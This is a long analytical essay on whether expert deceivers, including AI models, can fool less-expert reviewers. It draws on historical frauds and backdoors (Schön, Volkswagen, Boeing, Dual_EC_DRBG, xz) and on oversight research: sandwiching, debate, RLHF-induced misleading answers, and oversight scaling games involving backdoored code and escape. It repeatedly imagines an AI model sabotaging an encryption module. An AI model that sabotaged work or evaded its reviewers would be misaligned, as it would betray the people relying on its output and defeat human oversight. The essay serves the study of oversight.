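Li's earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes how she separated expertise from bias. She treated a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants who were related to the same number of committee members but to different numbers of long-serving members, who had more influence. If reviewers are better informed about related work, strong applicants should gain from having related reviewers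 and weak ones should lose. If reviewers are biased in favour of related work, both should gain. To estimate the quality of projects, including rejected ones, she looked for publications that matched the application and counted their citations.

Each additional influential committee member related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But if committees had treated these applicants as strangers, the quality of the research the NIH funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%, because they would also have lost what those members knew.

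Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsher on work close to their own, while Li found that they favoured it. The two results are compatible, since Boudreau's evaluators, at a medical school, did not know whose proposals they were reading, and Li's committees did. Li also defined closeness by citations, which reflect professional ties and respect as well as a shared topic. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, also suspect that social networks subtly influence scores, since the effect of expertise in their data could depend on how senior the reviewer and applicant were.

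A company choosing a cryptographer to review its module should hide the author's name if possible. The company still benefits from the specialist's knowledge, and she has less opportunity to favour a colleague. Godlee's trial gives some reason not to expect much from this, since hiding names did not help reviewers find more weaknesses, and reviewers who did not know the authors were, if anything, less likely to recommend rejection.

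### One flaw in an otherwise sound paper

*Keep calm and carry on* calls the BMJ trial with 607 reviewers one of the most robust examinations of peer review's inadequacies. The trial is a robust measure of how many errors reviewers list, but its test papers each contained nine major errors, and a saboteur would presumably not submit a paper like that.

Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each major error, as in the first BMJ paper, and finds each one independently. If a paper has nine errors, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. If it has one error, her chance is only 29%, and adding a second reviewer raises the chance that someone finds it to about 50%. In the trial, reviewers could find two or three errors and still reach the right verdict, and most did recommend rejecting the first paper. Reviewers who missed the only error in a carefully sabotaged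 paper would have no other reason to reject it.

However, Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to condemn the paper. If so, the 29% is too low for a reviewer who is reading an otherwise sound paper and has time to think. Time also matters because reviewers in the trial spent only about two hours on a paper, without pay. Some may have made less effort because they knew it was a study. Lack of time may be less of a problem for AI systems, which researchers have since also tested on planted errors.

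The editors and researchers who planted the errors wanted to see whether reviewers would find them, so they had no reason to make the errors deniable. Most of the errors concerned general methods that a medical reviewer can reasonably be expected to know. Nobody warned reviewers that an author might be malicious, but some BMJ reviewers searched for related publications and discovered that the papers came from articles already in print. A few of these reviewers concluded that somebody had deliberately corrupted the text and looked harder for errors, while others assumed that a published paper must be good.

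None of these reviewers had raw data to check the paper against. Without it, even an excellent statistician may be unable to tell a genuine result from an invented one if the author has kept the numbers consistent.

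## Historical cases of specialists who misled their reviewers

Court documents and investigators' reports can show whether a deception survived for years while people used the work, which experiments can't do because they last only a few hours or weeks. In the five main cases here, specialists misled, or may have misled, the people checking their work. In a sixth, the Sokal hoax, the author knew less about the reviewers' field than they did.

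### Data that only the author saw

Between about 2000 and 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in the United States, reported a series of breakthroughs in making organic materials work as superconductors, lasers and tiny transistors. In May 2002, after physicists raised suspicions, the laboratory appointed a committee to investigate. Its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had presented the same curves as measurements of different materials, and had produced other curves from a mathematical formula.

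Schön did not obviously know more physics than his coauthors, some of whom were distinguished specialists, but only he knew what had happened in his laboratory. He had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had deleted almost all the raw data, and none of the devices still worked. The committee cleared all his coauthors of misconduct.

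Schön's deception also depended on the trust of his colleagues and reviewers. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the senior coauthor, Bertram Batlogg, had asked Schön for more data and experimental details, but later decided that this had not been enough. On the generality view, such questions should have exposed an ordinary liar. When managers heard of problems in autumn 2001, they blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping, so the false data remained deniable for at least a few more months. Donald Levy, a journal editor, defended the referees who had approved the papers, saying that referees have to assume good faith because a paper becomes almost impossible to evaluate once they allow for fraud.

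Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, but the technique might simply have been hard to master. The investigation began because physicists noticed similar graphs in different papers. Durrani (2002), in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, traces the first suspicions to two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The investigating committee then obtained the numbers behind some graphs from early drafts. In one paper, one of two supposedly separate curves was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point.

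Spotting a repeated graph takes patience more than expertise, but other signs of misconduct required a specialist. For example, one set of results was so precise that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get it. The misconduct is well established, but the committee could not determine whether any of the reported effects were real. Schön maintained that he had observed them.

### Volkswagen and the official emissions test

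Volkswagen was able to mislead its reviewers because it knew exactly what their emissions test involved. In 2006, the company was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, were about to take effect. Its managers realised that they could not design an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough customers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions properly only while the test was running. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted all this in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, whose *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records the company's guilty plea to three felony counts in March 2017.

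The regulators were emissions specialists, but they did not know what this particular software did, and they relied on Volkswagen to disclose any part of the design that changed how the emissions controls worked. The company therefore knew more about its product than its reviewers did, much as Yee knew more about his voting program than the experts who reviewed it.

The deception also needed many people to keep quiet. Engineers objected to the software in autumn 2006, but a supervisor went ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, some cars developed faults that engineers suspected the software had caused. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. The company sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

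Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the official test's limit. The researchers could see that something was wrong without understanding the software or even knowing that it existed.

But their measurements did not show the cause. Volkswagen employees learned of the study in March 2014 and hid the truth from regulators for 17 months. As the regulators' questions became more specific, the employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In March 2015, staff of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured California's regulator that their larger diesel engine did not have the same problem. The regulator approved the engine the next day, although it also contained cheating software.

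The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting on 19 August 2015, but an employee ignored his instructions and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later.

This case poses a problem for the generality view, because people of apparently ordinary ability withstood specialist questioning for well over a year. Persistent questions eventually helped, but the regulators also ran more tests, had the power to refuse approval, and benefited from an employee who stopped cooperating with the deception. An AI model that sabotages a module alone has no colleague who might stop cooperating.

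### What Boeing told the FAA

In the Boeing case, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the missing information. Before an American airline can fly a new aircraft, one FAA group decides whether it is airworthy and another decides how much training pilots need. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group about MCAS, software in the new 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. At that time, MCAS could activate only in an extreme high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make.

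Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly all flying speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group but not the training group. In a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had discovered the change in November 2016 and deliberately concealed it from the training group. One wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

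The training group left MCAS out of its report and, in July 2017, required only training that could be done on a computer within hours. Simulator training would have cost airlines much more and made the aircraft less attractive to them. Avoiding it was one of Boeing's stated design objectives, and one of the pilots had written in 2014 that he would be blamed if the company lost tens of millions of dollars over it.

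The training group learned how far MCAS had been extended only after a 737 MAX crashed near Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing another 157. MCAS had activated on both flights.

It is less certain that anyone set out to deceive the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. A jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to a note later added to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The jurors took less than two hours, Koenig reports in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that the defence argued Forkner had not known of critical changes to the software and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. One juror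 saw the affair more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to the magazine *Flying*.

Boeing's admission does not prove anything against Forkner, who was not a party to the agreement. His acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove he committed a crime, so it does not show that the FAA had the facts. No trial of the company will settle the matter. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025. *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that victims' families lost their appeal the following March, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the appeals court declined to rehear it in May.

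Whichever account is right, the training group lacked a fact rather than expertise. Its members set training for a living, so they could presumably have seen why the change mattered if anyone had mentioned it. They might have learned of it simply by talking to the airworthiness group.

### A random-number generator from the NSA

Dual_EC_DRBG is much closer to the encryption example. It is a method of generating random numbers that encryption software uses to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can defeat most or all of the encryption that depends on them. The method came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also intercepts other people's. In 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, included it in a standard.

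The method uses elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics. According to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time, and its cryptographers, who were short of time, concentrated on the parts of the standard they knew best. He concludes that NIST "deferred extensively to NSA". Felten was one of seven outside experts whose individual assessments appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Even good cryptographers were generalists when reviewing this method, and the NSA knew more about elliptic curves than they did.

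In 2005, before NIST published the standard, specialists found that whoever chose certain fixed numbers in the method could also hold a secret that let them predict its output. The NSA had supplied those numbers. NIST knew about the problem and allowed users to generate their own numbers, but kept the NSA's as the default.

In 2007, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson made the risk widely known. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* showed that someone with the secret could predict Dual_EC_DRBG's future output after seeing a small amount of it. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use the method under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret and no plans to withdraw the method. It changed its advice only in September 2013, days after the press reported on an NSA programme to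 insert weaknesses into commercial encryption, described in documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

The NSA's intent in this case is an inference. The established facts are that the method could contain a secret way in, that the NSA chose the default numbers, and that it opposed fixing a separate defect, a slight bias in the output. People discovered only later that the fix would have made the secret impractical to exploit. None of this proves that the NSA kept the secret, or that it proposed the method for that purpose. Felten considers it "highly likely" that the NSA created a way in. Steven Lipner, another of the seven experts, was more cautious and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations. Shumow and Ferguson had explicitly declined to accuse NIST of planting anything, and did not know whether the method's designer was aware of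 the weakness.

In the 1970s, NIST consulted the NSA on an earlier encryption standard, DES, and the final version contained unexplained changes to the original design. Outside cryptographers suspected sabotage. Years later, they discovered a new way of attacking such systems and realised that one of the changes protected against it, though another, a shorter key, did weaken the standard. Caution is reasonable because protection and sabotage can look the same to a reviewer who doesn't know the reason for a change. The NSA's record of useful advice also gave NIST's staff some reason to trust it. Goldman thought this kind of evidence might be the best available to a novice.

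A specialist on NIST's staff would have understood the danger better and might have insisted on a safer design, but even an expert in elliptic curves could not have worked out whether the NSA had kept the secret. Felten thinks NIST should have rejected any method that could contain a hidden way in, instead of asking whether this one did. NIST could also have chosen new numbers at random in public. Either precaution would have worked without anyone having to judge the NSA's honesty.

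### The xz backdoor

Outside experts warned about Dual_EC_DRBG years before NIST acted, but nobody is known to have publicly warned about the backdoor in xz Utils before a user noticed its side effects. xz Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In early 2024, two releases contained hidden code that could have let an attacker into computers through their remote-login system.

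The attacker, who may have been one person or a group, used an account in the name of Jia Tan. Over more than two years, they had contributed useful work through the account and earned the right to publish new versions. The project had depended largely on one overstretched volunteer, and several other accounts had been used to press him to accept help. Many people suspect the attacker controlled these too, but nobody has publicly established who did.

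Freund (2024) announced the discovery on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins used a surprising amount of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. The logins took only about half a second longer than before. Freund was a database developer, not a security researcher, and he at first assumed that somebody had tampered with one Linux distributor's copy of the software. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the affected releases to late February and 9 March, so the backdoor lasted about five weeks. It had not yet reached the stable versions of Linux that most organisations use.

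The backdoor certainly existed, but the claim that the account's owner planted it is an inference. Delalande (2024), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes Freund's reasons for making it. Freund acknowledged that someone might have hacked the owner's computer, but thought this less likely because the owner had discussed on several mailing lists supposed "fixes" for the errors the backdoor caused.

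The attacker clearly had specialised knowledge of how Linux programs fit together, which made the backdoor possible. Few of the people who installed xz could have matched that knowledge, but few of them would have read the code anyway, and the backdoor got into their software because they trusted the project. According to Hackaday, even a reader who inspected the project's public code would have seen nothing wrong.

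### A hoax by an author who knew less

In 1996, Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. It argued that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. Sokal had filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics to see whether the editors would publish it if it sounded good and flattered their views. He revealed the hoax in a magazine when the article came out.

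Sokal knew more physics than the editors, who knew far more about cultural studies than he did. Being a physicist probably helped him, but the deception did not depend on advanced knowledge. Sokal maintained that any physics or mathematics undergraduate would have recognised the article as a spoof. The journal did not use outside reviewers at the time. The editors later said they had found the article a little hokey but took it for a scientist's sincere attempt to engage with philosophy.

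An author may be able to mislead reviewers without knowing their field better than they do if nobody checks the claims. One article in one journal can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that when an editor accepts a technical article, the author's credentials may have influenced the decision more than the technical content did.

### How much the deceptions owed to expertise

The table compares the six cases. The Boeing entry is based on the company's own admissions, and the Dual_EC_DRBG entry is based on the assumption that the NSA kept the secret.

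| Case | What the author knew and the reviewers did not | What else the deception needed | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | What he had really measured | Coauthors' trust and sole control of the data | About two years | Failed replications, then repeated graphs |
| Volkswagen | What its software did | Silence and false answers from many employees | Over six years of sales | Road measurements, then an employee |
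| Boeing | How far MCAS had been extended | FAA groups that did not share information | About two years | A fatal crash |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Elliptic curves, and the secret behind the numbers | NIST's trust in the NSA | Seven years in the standard | Outside cryptographers, then leaked documents |
| xz Utils | What was hidden in the releases | Years of building trust, and few reviewers | Five weeks | Slow logins |
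| Sokal | Physics, but not the editors' field | Sympathetic editors and no outside reviewer | Until publication | His own announcement |

All five main cases depended on trust and control of information as well as expertise. Institutional pressure was clear at Volkswagen and Boeing, where honesty would have cost a lot of money. It probably also affected NIST, since the Defense Department was already using Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA wanted to keep it. The pressure at Bell Labs is harder to identify, though the physicist Philip Anderson blamed growing careerism in a very competitive field.

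Trust is easy to come by, which weakens this as evidence against the sufficiency view. The four programmers in the encryption example trust the model because it has done good work before and nobody has told them not to. The author of a module also knows things about it that they don't. If deception needs only expertise plus the trust and private information that come with an ordinary job, the sufficiency view is wrong in theory but nearly right in practice. All five cases involved trust, so they can't show what expertise would achieve against reviewers who were suspicious from the start.

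Greater knowledge of the field made a clear difference only in the Dual_EC_DRBG and xz Utils cases. Schön, Volkswagen and Boeing misled people who understood the subject but lacked particular facts, which more specialists would not have supplied. Schön's coauthors needed to watch an experiment, and the FAA's training group needed to be told about a change. The conditional view therefore has to include two more conditions, that specialists have access to the facts and that somebody acts on what they say. NIST, for example, had specialists' warnings for eight years before it advised against Dual_EC_DRBG.

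An outsider clearly found the deception through its effects in two of the five cases, Volkswagen and xz Utils. Schön's case might partly count, because failed replications made people doubt his results before the repeated graphs revealed the fraud. Boeing's omission also came to light through its effects, but the effect was a crash. If anyone exploited Dual_EC_DRBG, the exploitation had no visible effects, as with the weakness in the encryption example.

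The difference may lie in what the deceivers wanted. Volkswagen, Boeing and Schön presented something as better than it was, and sooner or later a car, an aircraft or a scientific result has to work for other people. The xz attacker, and the NSA if the inference is right, wanted their product to work normally for everyone except its victims, which is sabotage in the sense of the encryption example. The xz attacker's mistake was to slow down logins.

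### The deceptions nobody found

These cases are known because someone discovered them or, in Sokal's case, because he confessed. Undiscovered deceptions are missing, and they probably differ from the known ones in the respects that matter here.

Suppose specialists carry out 100 deceptions. Fifty have effects that an outsider could notice, and people eventually discover 80% of these. The other fifty have no visible effects, and people discover only 10% of them. The record will then contain 40 + 5 = 45 cases, 40 of which (89%) had visible effects. A historian relying on this record would conclude that deceptions nearly always have visible effects, although only half of them do.

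The numbers are invented, but two of the real cases were nearly missed. Without the Snowden documents, Dual_EC_DRBG might still be a technical worry that NIST had dismissed. Freund might have ignored the half-second delay, and a more careful attacker might not have caused it.

The durations in the table are unreliable for the same reason. The table can include only deceptions that have ended. One that began in 2006 and is still going would have lasted longer than any of them.

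Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, told Physics Today when discussing the Schön case that his journals seldom if ever received hints of fabricated data, but that they did not know what they were failing to catch. He also wondered why anyone would invent spectacular results and risk discovery. Schön became famous partly because his spectacular results drew attention. A forger who wanted to avoid discovery could invent dull results, which other laboratories have less reason to repeat.

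Failed attempts are missing from the historical record too. If a reviewer rejects a suspicious piece of code on the first day, there is usually no investigation or report, and she may not realise that the flaw was deliberate. Even if the generality view is right and most narrow experts give themselves away within a week, the record could still look much as it does, with a few long deceptions by people who were unusually lucky or well placed. The cases show that deception by specialists can last for years, but we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

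Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose one team of auditors finds 20 sabotaged programs in a large collection, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain. But this assumes that a program one team misses is no harder for the other to find. If both teams are unable to detect a certain kind of sabotage, the estimate will leave those programs out.

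## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI

The historical cases do not show how much more a specialist knows about her field than a clever outsider. David Rein and colleagues measured the difference in 2023 with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after a correction for problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour on average and could use the web freely.

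Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. In the detection model, these figures would be rough values for p, the chance that a reviewer has the knowledge to recognise a flaw. The specialist had p = 1 in that model and missed the flaw 40% of the time. With p = 0.53, she would miss it 68% of the time.

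GPQA probably exaggerates the gap for ordinary work, because it was designed to contain questions that outsiders could not answer. But a saboteur who knows his reviewers would also look for questions they cannot answer. Checking someone else's answer also differs from answering a question, because the reviewer can see the reasoning and test each step. Other experiments have studied checking directly, usually with work produced by an AI system.

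### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments use a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It places the model between non-experts and specialists. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, which is better at the task than they are but may not do what they want. The specialists take no part until the end, when they grade the result. In the encryption example, the four programmers would supervise the model, and a cryptographer would then grade the module.

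Researchers use the specialists' marks to measure how much a method of supervision helped, because the non-experts cannot judge this themselves. This only works in fields where somebody still knows more than the model, or where the researchers already have the answers.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the design to test a system that breaks a website project into small choices a non-expert can make. The share of the user's requirements met in the final plan rose by up to 54% compared with ordinary conversation. However, an AI model played most of the non-experts, and another did most of the grading. The study also measured whether the model identified what the user wanted, which is a different problem from catching a model that identifies this correctly but delivers something else.

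Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022 with encouraging results. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked at the data again and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may simply have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and believed the model when they didn't. (They may also have talked longer about the harder questions.)

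That strategy works when people know things the model does not. It offers no protection in a field where the model knows more than the reviewer, because a reviewer who defers whenever she is ignorant will approve the flaws she cannot detect.

### What questioning the model achieved

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that most people know very little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each. Participants guessed the answer to each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model), and answered again. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

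Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

The model gave each of the 192 participants a wrong answer to one question. In 72 of these cases, the participant still ended up with the right answer. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Questioning by people who knew almost nothing about the subject therefore exposed about a fifth of the wrong answers.

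This gives some support to the generality view, which expects a narrow expert to contradict himself under questioning. But GPT-3.5 contradicted itself because it did not know the answer. A model that deliberately weakened an encryption module knows the flaw and can give a consistent technical account of everything else. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competent deceiver.

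Half the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, though it agrees with the research on debate.

### Twenty minutes of research

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers, each of whom worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their initial opinion, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, though not that the exact figure was 75%. Half the participants also received a list of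 things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Despite roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, they were no more accurate than someone who had believed every answer. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Specialists judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

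Researching the AI's answers also made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks four statements and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, even though the error is in a fifth. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for every correct answer did not remove the effect.

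Bias may not be the whole explanation, since some of the AI's wrong answers might have contained errors that also appear on ordinary websites. The participants' research did help somewhat, since they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Still, this result is discouraging for the four programmers, because if one of them spends an afternoon reading about the techniques in the model's module, she will find that they are real and that respectable people use them.

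Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that outsiders differ greatly in how well they can research an unfamiliar field, and that a company might do better to find out which of its programmers are good at it than to have all of them try. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores in the main experiment.

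### One adviser or two

People in these experiments mostly heard one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared hearing one side with hearing a debate. The 507 participants, recruited online, each made one judgment, choosing between a true statement and a false one. The statements covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion, and participants were not allowed to look anything up.

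Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one of the two statements in three short turns. Others had a consultancy session, in which they could question a single copy that argued for one statement. In these sessions, the model defended the false statement as readily as the true one.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
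|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The single adviser changed many people's minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Similarly, the sufficiency view predicts that a programmer who questions the model will feel reassured but judge no better than before. On the generality view, though, three exchanges may be too few to expose a liar.

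Debate did better, but an accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is modest when guessing would give 50%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Part of the improvement also reflects a low starting point. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, and the debate group happened to start with more wrong answers than the consultancy group. The best evidence for debate is that nearly five times as many people changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Still, an error rate of 42% would be too high for a company approving encryption modules.

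Combining judges' votes improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them into threes afterwards, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of the 72 groups. Weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, was right in 65.3%. Most of this gain is what majority voting alone would produce, because three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time will reach a correct majority about 61% of the time. Discussing the question for a few minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy.

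The arithmetic holds only if the judges' errors are independent. In half the groups, most members started with the wrong general belief. After debate, weighted voting was right in only 44% of those groups, compared with 86% of the others. Four programmers who all assume that tidy encryption code is safe would resemble the groups that started with the wrong belief.

AI judges gained less consistently. Without instruction about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and Google's small Gemma 3 model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training probably covered many of the facts already, so the debates had less to add. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how an AI judge would do in a field its training did not cover.

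Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to begin with a true or false belief and had them discuss the debates in panels of seven. On panels of copies of one model, judges who were outvoted but right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were outvoted and wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. A company that uses several AI reviewers should therefore probably avoid copies of one model, and should count the reviewers' votes before any discussion.

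### Debaters who do not choose their side

The researchers told each debater which statement to defend, so one debater always argued for the truth, with the same ability and the same number of words as the opponent. A company has to arrange this itself, and a second copy of the model that wrote the module might not argue for the truth.

Assigning sides may also have made the false statements easier to defeat, because a saboteur can choose a falsehood he is able to defend, while a model in the experiment had to argue for a claim someone else invented. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not performance against the worst claim an opponent could pick. However, they wrote the false statements to be plausible and required both debaters to keep their arguments consistent.

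The topics were also easier to judge than technical work. A judge needs no training to understand the claim that supersonic airliners once existed, but a debate about encryption may end on a step too technical for her to check. No specialist had checked the statements, so a few of the "correct" answers could be wrong.

### Training on human approval

The models in these experiments argued for false answers because somebody told them to, or because they were mistaken. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training could make a model misleading by accident. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, though in practice the reward often comes from an automatic stand-in for human judgment. If people approve of some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce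 more like them.

Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes more convincing. The readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward, the figures were 47% and 70%. The students accepted 30% of the faulty programs before training and 48% afterwards.

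The story model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on running them, and some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which resembled the tests people tend to write.

These models were much less capable than the people judging them, so they had neither local nor general superiority in any ordinary sense. If the result is sound, a model can learn through trial and error to get past a particular kind of reviewer without understanding people or the subject. This would undermine the generality view's assumption that managing reviewers takes broad social ability. The short time limits also matter, because three minutes is hardly enough to read a story of several thousand words.

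The result has since become doubtful. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported serious flaws in it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that assigned rewards was not given the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, and the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming tasks were also cut short.

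Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the reverse of the original finding. When they restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the model's reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline seems to have also depended on other details.

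They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead. The original measurements still show that people in a hurry accepted many wrong answers from a weak model, but they are poor evidence that normal training produces a misleading model. The unrealistic conditions are informative about sabotage, since they show what can happen when a system is rewarded for approval and cannot earn it honestly.

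### How the result depends on the gap

The experiments so far compare one or two models with one group of people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games against each other, in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it.

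They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the deceiver's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when the deceiver is 200 points ahead, and 9% when the gap is 400 points.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by scores from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slope of the line measures how much general ability helps in that game.

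The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of steps that gives the highest overall success rate.

| Game | What the deceiver tries to do | Estimated success of oversight | Does general ability help the deceiver? |
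|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out of a group while secretly eliminating its members | 13.5% | Yes, but it helps overseers more |
| Debate | Win over a judge | 51.7% | Hardly |
| Backdoor code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | 10.0% | Yes, more than it helps overseers |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% | Hardly |

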